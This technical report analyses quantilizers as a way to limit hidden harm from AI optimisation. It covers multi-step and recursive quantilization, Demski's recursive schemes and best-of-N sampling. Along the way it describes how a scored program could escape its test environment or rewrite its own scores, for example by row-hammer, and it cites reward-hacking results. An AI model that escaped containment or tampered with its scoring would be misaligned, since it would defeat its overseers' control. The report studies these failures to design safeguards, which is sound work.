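Somebody has to run a program to judge it by its results. Demski calls this the problem of running untrusted code. Giving a program a low probability under γ doesn't solve the problem if the system runs improbable programs anyway. Learning γ could also require far more runs than using it. If each of a million candidates has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking out of its test environment, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

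*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, also by Demski, describes a *row-hammer attack*, in which a program accesses parts of a computer's memory so rapidly that it flips nearby bits. A program could use this to raise its own score, or use a security hole to affect the outside world. Vanessa Kosoy calls a harmful program of this kind a *non-Cartesian daemon*, because it acts outside the system's intended inputs and outputs. A *Cartesian daemon* does its damage through the intended outputs. The cost bound covers harm from a Cartesian daemon's output, because that daemon has to be picked before its output can do harm. A non-Cartesian daemon can act while the system is still scoring it. It might rewrite the scores, γ or the random draw, and then the theorem would no longer describe what the system does.

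Cohen and Hutter consider such an attack unlikely from inside an imitator. Engineers build computers so that ordinary calculations don't have side effects, so a goal-directed part of the imitator would never have seen its choices affect anything beyond the calculation. Its simplest model would describe the outside world, which it has to predict, but would leave out any effect of its choices on that world, so it would have no reason to look for ways to cause such effects. This is a reasonable argument for a network trained only to predict people. It doesn't apply to programs made of random bits, which can have side effects without looking for them, or to programs selected for high scores, since selection favors any program that manages to change its own score.

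The danger therefore depends on the choice of γ. Sampling steps from human logs or runs of a trusted algorithm requires no unknown code unless the steps involve writing and running programs. A slightly altered network performs the same operations as the original on different numbers, so without tools it has few ways to attack the hardware. Arbitrary programs are the worst case, and the designer would need to run them in a restricted language without access to files, networks or the memory that holds the scores.

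## Choosing many computations in a row

The bound on risk for a single choice of computation assumes that everything after that choice follows fixed rules. A deliberating agent breaks this assumption because it quantilizes again at every step, and each draw can multiply the risk by another factor of 1/q.

Suppose the agent makes n choices. Let s be one complete deliberation, with all its computations and their results, and let γ(s) be its probability when the agent draws every computation directly from γ. At each step, quantilizing makes the chosen computation at most 1/q times as likely. The results don't affect the ratio, because a computation has the same chance of each result however the agent came to run it. Multiplying over the steps gives

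P(s) ≤ γ(s)/qⁿ.

With q = 0.1, the factor is 1,000 after three steps and ten billion after ten. Suppose a disaster requires three computations in a row: scanning a network for weaknesses, writing a program that exploits one, and running it. If careful analysts would take each step with probability 0.1 after taking the previous ones, an agent sampling from γ completes the sequence one time in 1,000. If each step has the highest score, a 0.1-quantilizer completes the sequence every time.

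### Two games

MIRI warned that quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and Taylor's two-game example shows why. In each game the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount, and the base distribution is uniform. An agent that quantilizes each game separately with q = 1/8 names a number above 0.875 both times. An agent that quantilizes once over pairs of numbers, ranked by their sum, picks at random among the pairs that add up to at least 1.5, which make up an eighth of all pairs.

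Now suppose harm occurs only when both numbers are above 0.875. The base distribution produces such a pair one time in 64. Separate quantilizing produces one every time, which is 64 times as often as the base distribution. Joint quantilizing produces one an eighth of the time, which is 8 times as often as the base distribution.

The joint agent earns less, about 1.67 on average against 1.875. But separate quantilizing can also meet a limit of 8 if the agent raises q to about 0.354 in each game, and then it earns only 1.65. For the same guarantee, choosing jointly gets a slightly higher score. (The average scores are new here.)

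### Harms that add up separately

The factors don't multiply if the total harm is the sum of a harm from each step and no step affects another. The ordinary bound then applies to each term, so the expected total harm is at most 1/q times the expected total under the base distribution, however many steps there are.

For example, an agent might check 100 unrelated lemmas, each in a fresh workspace with no shared notes. If an ordinary check overloads a server one time in 10,000, an agent that draws every check from γ causes 0.01 overloads on average, and a 0.1-quantilizer causes at most 0.1 on average.

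Both conditions matter, because harms can add up over time while earlier steps still change what later steps do. Then the harm at step t depends on t choices, so it is at most 1/qᵗ times its value under γ. This extension is also new here, and it gives the later steps of a long deliberation hardly any protection.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows the effect in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. The score penalized the cost of insulin, so a trained controller tended to give slightly less insulin than the base policy. Each of its choices stayed close to the base policy's, but the patients' glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

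### Trades that spell out a program

Taylor's share-trading example shows what can go wrong when harm depends on a combination of steps. Every minute, an AI buys or sells one share of Google, and each is equally likely under the base distribution. A computer elsewhere records a 0 for each purchase and a 1 for each sale, and after a million trades it runs the resulting file as a program. If the trades happen to encode the source code of a hostile AI, running the file starts that AI.

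No single trade in this sequence is more than twice as likely as under the base distribution. But the trader is certain to produce the whole sequence, which a coin would produce with probability 1 in 2^1,000,000. A designer who assumed that harms add up would miss this difference and conclude that the trader is at most twice as dangerous as a coin.

Taylor noted that quantilizing each trade independently would not cause this, because nothing would coordinate the trades. Her example is an argument against assuming that harms are additive, and she suspected that quantilizing independently is usually safe. She left open whether some condition on harms could allow independent quantilizing while ruling out the coded program.

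That reassurance applies less to a deliberating agent, because the agent has a memory. It scores each computation using its current beliefs and notes, which earlier computations produced, so it can continue a pattern that it started a hundred steps ago. This link between steps also makes deliberation useful. In the simulation example from the background section, a second simulation was worth running only because the agent might follow it with a third. If the value of a step depends on the steps around it, the harm it does probably depends on them too.

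An agent writing software is a realistic version of the trader example. Each line can be one that programmers write every day, and the agent chooses each line to fit the ones before it. The finished program can still be one that no programmer in the base distribution would have written.

### The price of a fixed total

A designer can insist that no deliberation become more than 100 times as likely as under γ. With n choices, this requires qⁿ to be at least 1/100, so each step gets very little room:

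| Choices | Smallest q per step | Share of γ that each step may discard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 37% |
| 100 | 0.955 | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.995 | 0.5% |

Over 100 choices, the agent can avoid about the worst 4.5% of computations at each step and must otherwise behave like γ. Whether that is useful depends on how good γ already is. Suppose a task needs 100 right steps in a row. If a step from γ is right 95.5% of the time, γ succeeds 1% of the time, while a quantilizer whose score perfectly separates right steps from wrong ones discards all the wrong steps and always succeeds. If a step is right only 90% of the time, γ succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts and the same quantilizer about once in 380.

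The designer doesn't have to divide the allowance evenly. Two steps with q = 0.1 use all of it, and the agent can draw the other 98 steps directly from γ. The agent can also decide during the deliberation which steps get a smaller q, as long as it sets q before each draw and the product of all the values of q never falls below 1/100. This rule is new to this report, and it follows from multiplying the limits for each step along whichever path the agent takes.

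### When the agent decides when to stop

The calculation with q = 0.955 assumed exactly 100 choices. An agent that can choose "stop" also controls the number of choices, n, so the exponent is no longer fixed.

Suppose γ gives "stop" a probability of 0.05 at every step, and the score always ranks "stop" last because more thinking always seems worthwhile. A deliberation sampled from γ makes 20 choices on average, including the choice to stop. With q = 0.955, the agent discards nearly all of the probability of stopping, and the average rises to about 190 choices. The share of deliberations that get past 100 choices rises from 0.6% to 59%, the intended factor of 100. The share that get past 200 rises from 0.0035% to 35%, a factor of 10,000. If the designer lowers q to 0.95, the agent discards the rest of the probability of stopping and never stops.

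*Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* makes the corresponding point about language models.

That 2026 paper adds up a model's divergence from a reference model token by token. The sum equals the divergence over complete outputs only if both calculations cover the same complete outputs, because the probability of a complete output includes the probability of stopping where it ends.

A hard limit on the number of steps makes the exponent fixed again. Alternatively, the agent can keep a running product of its values of q and, once it has used up the allowance, draw everything from γ, including "stop". It may then think for a long time, but no deliberation, however long, becomes more than 100 times as likely as under γ.

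### Counting the selection in bits

These factors are easier to handle as logarithms. Each quantilized choice applies log₂(1/q) bits of selection, and the bits add across steps. With q = 1/8, one game uses 3 bits and two separate games use 6, while a joint choice over both games uses 3. A hundred choices with q = 0.1 use 332 bits, but a limit of 100 on the combined factor allows only 6.6 bits.

The forum user itaibn0 used this way of counting in 2021 to dismiss quantilizers, in a post listed by GreaterWrong. The argument is that a quantilizer performs about as well as a perfect maximizer that has to describe its strategy in log₂(1/q) bits, give or take a constant. It has two halves:

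- Any strategy with an n-bit description makes up roughly one part in 2ⁿ of all random strategies, so a quantilizer with q near that value does at least as well as the best of them.
- In a fixed pseudo-random list of strategies, one of the first few multiples of 2ⁿ entries almost certainly belongs to the top 1/2ⁿ. The maximizer can name that entry's position in about n bits.

Since MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its outputs and found this unsatisfactory, itaibn0 concluded that quantilizers fail too.

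A commenter replied that the argument assumes random strategies, and that the result depends on the base distribution. Almost all random motor commands leave a coffee-making robot twitching on the floor, so only an extremely small q produces coffee. But suppose people steer the robot with a joystick and succeed half the time. A quantilizer that samples from the top quarter of their attempts does better than they do, and it uses only 2 bits of selection. It resembles a human imitator whose random seed comes from a superintelligence that can send just 2 bits.

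The reply seems right for a single choice. Two bits of selection among human attempts leave the result close to what people do, which we couldn't infer from the number of bits alone. But the reply depends on the total number of bits staying small. With 2 bits at each of 100 steps, the superintelligence sends 200 bits, enough to single out one deliberation among 2^200 equally likely ones. The whole deliberation can then be one that no human would produce, even if every step looks human.

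### Quantilizing once over whole deliberations

One remedy, suggested by the joint choice in Taylor's games, is for the agent to draw complete deliberations from γ, score each one as a whole, and pick at random from the top fraction q. Any kind of deliberation is then at most 1/q times as likely as it is under γ, regardless of how many steps it has or how they interact. If γ completes the scan, the exploit and the attack one time in 1,000, an agent with q = 0.1 completes all three at most 1% of the time.

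The agent has to run deliberations to score them, which multiplies the harm from running them. If the designer knows the cut-off score in advance, the agent can keep drawing deliberations until one passes. This takes 1/q draws on average, so the expected harm is 1/q times that of a single draw. This result is new to this report and assumes that the runs don't affect one another. Using a fixed pool multiplies the harm by the size of the pool, which can be much larger than 1/q. But finding the cut-off requires some earlier runs.

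The larger problem is the number of runs needed to find one of the rare good deliberations. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of producing a string of D zeros from a generator that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability. Drawing whole strings until one is right takes an average of 2ᴰ × D calls to the generator. Checking each digit with a perfect verifier and redrawing the wrong ones takes an average of 2D calls. For 20 digits, the first method takes about 21 million calls and the second takes 40.

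Both methods make the string of zeros about a million times as likely as the generator does, so the method that uses less compute is no milder than the other. An agent that samples whole deliberations needs a huge number of runs to select strongly, which limits how strongly it can select, but stepwise selection removes that limit.

Errors in the score also accumulate when the agent chooses step by step. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, give an example where the goal is a random string of the letters *a*, *b* and *c* that contains no *c*. Suppose the score is 10% too high for partial strings that end in *a*. The agent then picks *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over 400 letters, this adds about ten *a*'s, which is within ordinary random variation. Over 10,000 letters, it adds about 240, nearly five times the ordinary variation, so the agent's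 strings hardly resemble the intended ones.

### Backtracking as a middle way

To fix this, Rohatgi and colleagues let the agent undo steps. At each point it either adds a step or erases the last one, with probabilities that depend on the base model and on an estimate of how promising the partial result is. They set the rule for erasing so that errors in these estimates cancel out, provided the score for a finished result is exact and each estimate is within a constant factor of the truth. The running time then grows roughly as the cube of the number of steps, instead of exponentially.

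A quantilizer over whole deliberations fits this method if every deliberation above the cut-off counts as 1 and every other as 0. The agent then needs to estimate the chance that a partial deliberation will end above the cut-off. This application is new here. The method approximates the target distribution, and an error of 1% in total probability could add one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe, so the error has to be small compared with c/q. Erasing a step from the notes also doesn't undo the step's outside effects, such as sending a message or overloading a server.

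The assumption about the estimates is also strong. If the estimates are accurate only on average, Rohatgi and colleagues can still prove that the method rarely makes a typical good result much *less* likely than it should be. But the cost bound requires a guarantee that no bad result becomes much *more* likely.

### Limiting how often each state occurs

Vanessa Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* avoids sampling whole deliberations by choosing a policy, a rule for what to do in every state. The designer supplies a base policy, and the hidden cost is an unknown penalty attached to each state, added up over time with later penalties counting for less. The agent maximizes

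expected score − η × (largest ratio of its visits to a state to the base policy's visits),

where the largest ratio is taken over all states, visits have the same time weighting as the penalties, and η is the price the designer puts on hidden cost. The ratio does the job of 1/q, but it applies once to the whole run.

For the three-step attack, the relevant state is the one in which the exploit has run. The base policy reaches it one time in 1,000. A policy that keeps the ratio at ten or less reaches it at most one time in 100, even if each step looks only mildly unusual.

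Kosoy's polynomial-time algorithm is practical only if there aren't too many states. But the penalty can depend only on the state, so each state must record whatever the harm depends on. In the share trader's case, each state would have to record every trade so far, giving 2^1,000,000 possible states by the end. The same problem arises in deliberation whenever the harm depends on the detailed contents of the agent's notes.

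Laidlaw and colleagues tested a softer version, which penalizes the agent according to how much the states and actions it visits differ from those the base policy visits. In the diabetes simulator, the true reward (in thousands) was −72.6 for the base policy, −73.4 for the best agent with a per-step penalty, −47.6 for the best agent with a penalty on visits, and −599 for an agent with no penalty. Penalizing visits also did better than penalizing each step in the other three environments where the two approaches differ. The paper proves that, in general, almost no per-step penalty can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

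*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports a less encouraging result in four small grid worlds. It tests whether any weight on such a penalty would rank a policy trained on the true reward above both the safe starting policy and a policy that exploits the score. In many of the training runs, no weight did. Suppose the starting policy scores 10, the true-reward policy scores 12 and differs from it by 4 units, and the exploiting policy scores 20 and differs from it by 5. The true-reward policy beats the starting policy only if the weight is below 0.5, but beats the exploiting policy only if the weight is above 8. Limiting the distance from the starting policy can't separate real improvements from exploits when both take the agent about as far from it.

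Choosing among whole policies also requires care about how to weight them. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes a case where many policies collect a false reward from the same state, so a random pick among the high scorers almost always leads to that state. The proposed agent samples only among policies that get their reward from different states. A quantilizer with a trusted base distribution avoids this problem only if the policies that exploit the state have a small *combined* probability. A designer who gave every distinct policy equal weight would count each trivial variant of the exploit separately.

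Whole deliberations can form a sequence too. An agent that works on one task after another and keeps its notes can start something in one deliberation and finish it in the next. Three linked tasks with q = 0.1 again give a factor of 1,000, even if the agent quantilizes only once per task. The designer then has to either erase the notes between tasks, which discards what the agent learned, or make all the tasks share one allowance.

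## Quantilizing at several levels

To quantilize over computations, an agent must first draw candidates and score them, which is itself computation and can also go wrong. A designer might therefore quantilize over ways of scoring computations, then over ways of choosing a way of scoring, and so on without end.

Whether extra levels help depends on what each level supplies to the one below. The cost bound on the choice below holds for any number of levels if each supplies only a ranking, but it can disappear after a few levels if each supplies the base distribution.

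### Filtering the same options twice

Suppose an agent quantilizes over trades with q = 0.1, treats the result as a new base distribution, and quantilizes again with q = 0.1 and the same score. The top tenth of the top tenth is the top hundredth, so the two passes are equivalent to a single pass with q = 0.01. In general, passes with q₁ and q₂ are equivalent to a single pass with q = q₁ × q₂.

For the stock trader, the second pass raises the chance of a crash from 1% to 10%, so a trader that was worth running after one pass does more harm than good after two.

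If the passes use different scores, their order matters. Suppose a second score measures caution and ranks the dull trade first, then the decent one, the shrewd one and the manoeuvre. Filtering by profit with q = 0.1 and then by caution with q = 0.5 always yields the shrewd trade, which earns 12. Filtering by caution first leaves only the dull trade, which earns 2, so the profit filter changes nothing. In either order, no trade becomes more than 20 times as likely as under D, because this bound holds whatever the two scores are.

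### A computation and then an action

An agent could also quantilize over computations with q₁ and then, once it has a result, over actions with q₂. If the designer fixes both γ and D beforehand, the limit on harm depends on where the harm comes from:

| Source of harm | Limit, relative to drawing from γ and D |
| --- | --- |
| The computation alone | 1/q₁ |
| The action alone | 1/q₂ |
| The two in combination | 1/(q₁q₂) |

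This breakdown is new to this report. It follows from the caps on the two draws, which together limit the probability of drawing both computation x and action a to at most γ(x)D(a)/(q₁q₂). Total harm is therefore at most the sum of the three kinds of harm, each multiplied by its own factor.

In the office assistant example with q₁ = q₂ = 0.1, a worm gets into the notes at most one time in 100,000. Quantilizing the action still lets the assistant email the notes every time, because D already does so 30% of the time. Sending a worm does harm of 1,000, so the expected harm is at most 0.01. If the assistant quantilized only the action, an unrestrained search could put a worm in the notes every time, and the expected harm could reach 1,000.

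### Letting a higher level choose the score

An agent can also have a higher level that chooses how to score the computations. As long as γ and q₁ stay fixed, a computation x still has probability at most γ(x)/q₁, whichever scoring method the agent uses. The proof for a mild final choice also applies here, because it holds even if an adversary picks the scores. A designer can add ten more levels, each choosing how the level below ranks its options, without weakening the limit on x's probability.

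The extra levels can still do harm while they run. If each of m levels quantilizes over its own fixed base distribution, the expected harm from running a computation at any one level is at most 1/q times the ordinary average for that level, and these amounts add up. Ten levels with q = 0.1 could therefore do 100 times the harm of one ordinary scoring computation, if ordinary computations at every level are about equally harmful. For harms that need a particular computation at every level, the factors multiply, as they do over a sequence of steps. (These limits are also new here.)

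Letting a higher level choose q is riskier. If a faulty level sets q to one in a million, the computation below it can become a million times as likely as under γ. The designer can prevent this by fixing a minimum value for q. Demski's models address the case where a higher level chooses the base distribution, which has no safeguard this simple.

### Learning the base distribution by quantilizing

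In Demski's 2018 idea, the designer believes the score is accurate on *some* distribution of plans but doesn't know which, so the agent has to learn it. Learning is a search, and searching hard could turn up a distribution that only looks safe, so the agent quantilizes that search as well. This requires a base distribution over distributions, which the agent also has to learn, so the problem repeats.

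The lowest level contains plans. The next contains distributions over plans, and a good distribution includes only plans that the score evaluates correctly. One level higher, a good distribution includes only distributions that the learning method below it can be expected to evaluate correctly. An agent could never learn infinitely many levels separately, so Demski wanted it to learn one distribution for all of them, something like a general human sense of which methods aren't suspicious.

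The agent would start with very broad beliefs about what might be safe, so it would hardly optimize. By default, it would ask people questions, preferring those that settle the most important ambiguities. Demski called the idea fairly hopeless but pursued it to see where it led.

### A distribution that reproduces itself

In November 2020, *Learning Normativity* turned the idea into a formal model. Every option is a package of four things: an answer to the task at hand, a score, a base distribution over packages, and a value of q. In practice, a package would be a program or neural network that can produce all four. The quantilizer uses the score from one package, the base distribution from a second and the q from a third, and returns a new package. Each of these three inputs can itself come from a quantilizer, so a tree ten levels deep needs 59,049 starting packages.

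In the model, the way to avoid an endless tree is to find a *stationary distribution*. If the agent draws three packages from such a distribution and quantilizes with them, the resulting package has the same distribution. Adding another level would not change the distribution, so the agent can draw a single package and use its answer.

A stationary distribution can be bad. For example, suppose the base distribution in package B gives all its probability to B. If every starting package is B, every later package is also B, however harmful B is. This example is new to this report. Demski expects many "crazy" stationary distributions and chooses the distribution of starting packages to select among them.

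The outcome therefore depends on the starting point. Jérémy, who reviewed the proposal in 2021 with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, sees the same weakness in any level that ends the regress by accepting feedback about itself. Such a level depends heavily on its initial assumptions, and two self-examining processes might not reach the same conclusions.

A designer can't choose the start by testing packages one at a time either, because the quantilizer combines several of them. Demski compares this to flipping a biased coin twice and checking whether exactly one flip comes up heads. This happens 18% of the time with a coin that lands heads 10% of the time, and 50% of the time with a fair coin. With a coin halfway between them, which lands heads 30% of the time, it happens 42% of the time, not 34%, the average of the two results. A mixture of two kinds of starting package can likewise behave differently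 from the average of the two.

People correct the system by giving evidence about packages. They can mark an answer as wrong, check a package's base distribution against records of human behavior, or show how one score should be used to evaluate another. Evidence against a package also counts against every starting distribution that tends to produce it, so in principle people can teach every level through one mechanism. This takes a huge amount of computation, because the only known way to see what a starting distribution leads to is to build a large tree and run it many times.

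The model has a further flaw that more computing power wouldn't fix. Harmful starting packages can select successors that look harmless but contain subtle bugs. The harmful packages then disappear, while the bugs remain in every later generation. People who inspect the stationary distribution won't find the original packages, so they can't penalize them there.

They could mark those packages down in the starting distribution, but no higher level selected them, so the correction wouldn't spread to whatever pattern of selection produced them. The only solution Demski saw was to require the starting distribution to be stationary already, so that evidence against a package at the start would count against it everywhere. Nobody knows how to find such distributions without repeatedly running packages that may be harmful.

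### Question-answering systems that judge each other

A month later, *Recursive Quantilizers II* replaced the packages with question-answering systems. The agent can ask such a system which lemma to try next, how to score other systems, or which distribution over systems would be safe to sample from. The procedure has four steps:

1. People supply a base distribution over systems and a score, and the agent quantilizes.
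2. A faster model learns to imitate the resulting distribution. Demski calls this *distillation*.
3. The agent draws two systems from that model, gets a score from one and a base distribution from the other, and quantilizes with them. Fresh pairs of systems give a whole new distribution.
4. Another model learns to imitate the new distribution, and the agent goes back to the third step until a further round changes nothing.

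The value of q can stay fixed, or a third system can supply it. Ten rounds after the first would take 2,047 quantilizations to produce one final system without distillation. Distillation lets the agent start each round from two quick draws.

Demski adapted this from *iterated amplification*, a method associated with Paul Christiano in which a person answers hard questions with a model's help, the model learns to imitate the assisted person, and the cycle repeats. A person makes the decisions at every stage, which may be good for safety but may also limit what the system can do. Demski's version lets systems replace human ways of reasoning with better ones if earlier systems, which people trained, approve the change.

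It also gives people more control over the start, because their feedback directly determines the first score. They can rule out a bad pattern of reasoning in the first round. They can also mark down systems that would fail to penalize that pattern in others, and systems that would fail to penalize those systems. The score comes from a separately drawn system, which may detect different mistakes, so no system scores itself.

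Later systems can interpret the same feedback less literally. The first score might count only explicit ratings, while a later one might also reflect what the reviewer meant, as inferred from their written comments. Demski wants people's literal feedback to always shape the first round and the final result to reflect a more careful reading of that feedback.

Distillation introduces an error that the cost bound doesn't cover. Suppose one in 100,000 systems in a quantilized distribution is catastrophic, and the model trained to imitate that distribution misplaces 0.1% of its probability. If that 0.1% goes to catastrophic systems, their rate rises about a hundredfold, to one in 1,000, even though the model imitates the rest of the distribution correctly. This calculation is original to this report.

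### How quickly the risk grows

Even with perfect distillation, Demski doubts that the scheme keeps a useful guarantee: "Quantilizers bound risk, but iteration increases risk arbitrarily." In the simplest version of this worry, each level's output distribution becomes the next level's base distribution. If c is one in a million and q = 0.1, the risk is at most one in 100,000 after one level and one in 10,000 after two. After six levels the bound reaches 100%, because the six passes together allow as much selection as one quantilizer with q = 0.000001.

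However, a question-answering system doesn't have to pass on the distribution that produced it. A sound system could describe a fresh base distribution as safe as the one people supplied at the start. Suppose all sound systems do this, but one corrupt input, whether it supplies the score or the base distribution, is enough to corrupt the result. Let rₖ be the limit on risk after the first quantilization and k further levels. Then

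r₀ = c/q and rₖ₊₁ = 2rₖ + c/q,

which gives

rₖ = (2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1) × c/q.

The recursion and its solution are new to this report. The number in brackets is the number of quantilizations in the tree. Each has a chance of at most c/q of going wrong when its inputs are sound, and a single failure can spoil the final result. With the same c and q, ten further levels contain 2,047 quantilizations, so the chance of a spoiled final result is at most about 2%. This limit reaches 100% after 16 further levels. The November model has three inputs per quantilization, and if any of them can spoil the result, the limit is 89% after ten further levels.

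The claim that a corrupt score can spoil the result seems to conflict with the proof that no score, even one chosen by an adversary, can raise an option's probability above its cap.

The answer depends on what c counts. A base distribution may contain many poor systems that do little damage by themselves. A sound score ranks them low, but a corrupt score can rank them first. If one is selected, it supplies a poor score or base distribution to the next level. If c leaves such systems out, either input can make the result poor, and the limit roughly doubles with each level.

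If c includes every system that would mislead a later level, only the source of the base distribution matters. The limit is then (k + 1) × c/q, which is 0.011% after ten further levels. This result is also new here. The limit is far below 2%, but a designer gets it only if misleading systems are as rare as one in a million.

Demski doesn't expect them to be rare. A random choice in ordinary quantilization may be mediocre without being dangerous, but in a recursive tree, a randomly chosen poor score selects a bad system, which supplies an input to another quantilization, and nothing in the procedure corrects the result. Demski describes the safe starting points as a *basin of attraction*, a region from which each round leads to something better. The first base distribution has to put the agent inside that region with very high probability, so it is harder to find than a distribution over single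 steps, where c already has to be far below q.

### A catastrophe rate that halves each round

Demski also suggests that the risk might stay small if each round nearly always produces better scores and base distributions. Later systems would then be better at recognizing catastrophes and could select against problems that earlier systems could only avoid by optimizing less. Each round would add less risk than the one before, and the total could be negligible even over infinitely many rounds. Demski couldn't show that the improvement would be large enough.

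The comment that proposes sampling near a trusted reasoner makes this more specific. It suggests, tentatively and without working out how risk accumulates, that each new system might have to cut the chance of catastrophe in half. Suppose this works, so that the catastrophe rate is c in the first round, c/2 in the next and c/4 after that. In a single chain, where each result depends on only one earlier system, the total is at most

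c/q × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2c/q.

With c = 10⁻⁶ and q = 0.1, this is 0.002%, however long the chain is.

Halving hardly helps in a tree where either of two inputs can spoil the result, because the limit becomes about (4/3) × 2ᵏ × c/q, which still doubles with every level. These calculations are also new to this report.

| Further levels | Either input can spoil the result | The same, with c halving | Single chain, with c halving |
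| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| 5 | 0.063% | 0.043% | 0.002% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 1.4% | 0.002% |
| 15 | 66% | 44% | 0.002% |

This is because half the quantilizations in the tree belong to the first round. With ten further levels, 1,024 of the 2,047 use inputs that people supplied, and their catastrophe rate never falls. Even if every later round were perfectly safe when given sound inputs, the limit would still be 1,024 × c/q, or about 1%.

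Halving the rate is also hard to verify, because each halving doubles the number of clean test draws needed. Ten halvings raise that number from three million to three billion. The comment's alternative is to have earlier systems estimate the risk, with the caveat that one bad estimate in the chain could itself become a catastrophe.

The same comment suggests that each new system should improve on the last in its answers to example questions, the safety of its thinking, the base distributions it proposes and the scores it gives. The process stops if it can't safely exclude the current system and its predecessors. This is a sensible stopping rule, but it makes the selection stricter. If half the candidates are better in each respect and the four respects are independent, only one candidate in 16 is better in all four. To choose only among those, the agent needs q to be at most 1/16, which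 raises the factor on hidden cost from 2 to at least 16.

### Catching a bad input

Since smaller risks in later rounds don't stop the doubling, the later rounds have to resist bad inputs. Let s be the probability that one corrupt input actually spoils the result. The recursion becomes

rₖ₊₁ = 2s × rₖ + c/q.

If s is below 1/2, the limit levels off at or below (c/q)/(1 − 2s). With s = 0.25, that is 2c/q, the same as for the halving chain. If s is above 1/2, the limit still grows exponentially. A designer who wants unlimited levels therefore has to show that a corrupt input fails more often than it succeeds. This threshold is original to this report, and Demski's procedure does not ensure that an agent would meet it.

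Drawing several systems for each job might help. Suppose the agent draws three scoring systems and gives each candidate the median of their scores. It also draws three systems to propose base distributions and gives each candidate the median of their probabilities, with any leftover probability going to a harmless default. Each result can then be corrupt only if at least two of the three systems behind it are. If systems fail independently and sound ones use similar scales, the risk stays near 2c/q, because two failures in the same group are rare.

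These are demanding assumptions. The systems come from the same distilled model, so they could share a fault that voting would not correct. If sound systems propose very different base distributions, the middle probability of nearly every candidate may be close to zero, and the agent would almost always fall back on the default.

Demski has other doubts about whether quantilizers suit this job. Each round forms a new account of good reasoning using only the principles from the previous round, so nothing guarantees that the rounds are consistent with each other. The system from one round might pay to exchange A for B, and its successor might pay to exchange B for A, leaving the agent with A and less money. A quantilizer also returns a single system, so it isn't well suited to combining several partial experts, and the agent's beliefs about the world aren't central to how it works.

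A commenter on the post compares the buildup of risk to evolution. Organisms can't change themselves arbitrarily within one generation, which limits what can go wrong, but over many generations hardly anything limits where a species ends up.

### Whether people can judge the higher levels

To be sound, a system has to learn from people what sound reasoning is at every level. Rohin Shah, lead author of the *Alignment Newsletter*, doubted that people can teach this. The scheme seemed to him to rely on good human feedback at arbitrarily high levels, where people often overlook things that would be obvious in a concrete case.

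Demski raised a similar problem in 2018. To judge a distribution, a person has to look at typical and atypical members, be confident that they are representative, and check the code for signs that it is pursuing a goal of its own. A reviewer who can tell that a plan is dangerous may have no opinion about a distribution over distributions of plans.

In reply, Demski agreed that this was a significant barrier and that people would need to provide a lot of information about many levels. But the system only has to be *able* to use feedback at every level, because it can extend what it learns at lower levels to higher ones. For example, a lesson about not manipulating people applies to choosing a plan, choosing a score and choosing how to choose a score.

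Demski expects this kind of transfer because one compact system has to answer questions at all levels. If a person corrects a third-level judgment, the correction teaches the system about that level and also shows it how to judge third-level judgments, which is a fourth-level skill. A suitable fifth level would have to approve of a fourth level with that skill. Feedback about the reasoning process transfers even more directly, since advice on handling probabilities applies wherever the system reasons under uncertainty.

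Shah then asked whether Demski would accept a version limited to five levels if people could give no useful feedback at level six or above. Demski said it would depend on why they couldn't. If they lacked the working memory, the system should reason as though it had the feedback they would have given with more of it. But a system that learns from people could just as easily conclude that people reason badly at high levels and copy the bad reasoning. It has to learn which limitations to correct, and nobody has shown that it would learn this from feedback at the lower levels.

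They also disagreed about whether early feedback could do lasting damage. Shah worried that the first few corrections would determine how the system interprets all later ones, and could lead it to ignore them. Demski proposed pooling all corrections and restarting training whenever people add to the pool, so that no correction gets priority for coming first. Demski conceded that constant restarts would be impractical and offered them as an ideal to approximate. Without them, a system that has gone through several rounds may be so confident that it dismisses a correction as a human mistake.

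Shah also questioned the goal, arguing that designers may not need a special scheme for feedback at all levels, because a simple training method can produce a system that interprets people more carefully than the method itself does. Shah would rather use methods that work for now, and detect and fix their failures, than look for one that works at any level of capability. Shah's example was the list of approved situations described earlier.

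Demski's main concern about that approach is that designers might underestimate how capable a system is and rely on tools suited to a weaker one. This is a good reason to want a large safety margin, but a weaker reason to add levels, because they use up the margin. When either input can spoil the result, the limit is 0.063% for five further levels and 2% for ten. Unless higher levels catch more errors than they introduce, Shah's five-level version is safer, even if people could give perfect feedback at level six.

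### Stopping at a simple procedure

The regress can also end at a procedure that people can check completely. Demski's 2018 sketch allowed for this by letting the levels end in extremely simple, trusted operations. For an agent that quantilizes over computations, the designer could fix γ, D and both values of q, and have the agent score each computation with a short, known calculation, as Russell's Othello program does. The agent would then not decide how to score computations, so there would be nothing to quantilize at the level above.

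The disadvantage is that simple scores are crude. If a score is unrelated to a computation's real value, the agent does no better on average than drawing from γ. But a crude score doesn't weaken the cost bound, whereas a learned base distribution can. So if the designer wants part of the agent to improve through learning, the score is the better choice, provided the computations that produce it are safe to run.

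People can still replace γ between runs, but they need to be careful about building the new one from the agent's own logs. The logs are an obvious source, since a year of them might contain thousands of successful computations on problems that no human analyst worked on. But a quantilizer produced them, so if the original γ had a catastrophe rate of one in a million and q was 0.1, the rate in the logs could be one in 100,000. An agent that quantilizes over a γ copied from those logs is filtering twice. If its designers repeat this every year, the bound on the catastrophe rate rises tenfold each time, and after the sixth quantilization it reaches 1 and guarantees nothing. They can avoid this by building each new γ from human work, or by having people review the logs and estimate the catastrophe rate again before the agent samples from them.

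## Evidence from language models that select among lines of reasoning

Language-model systems already do something close to quantilizing over computations when they use best-of-N sampling to choose among lines of reasoning. The model's ordinary sampling distribution corresponds to γ. The score comes from a *reward model*, a second network that grades responses, or from a *verifier*, a program or model that checks them. The number of samples, N, controls the selection pressure, because best-of-N makes any line of reasoning at most N times as likely as it is under γ.

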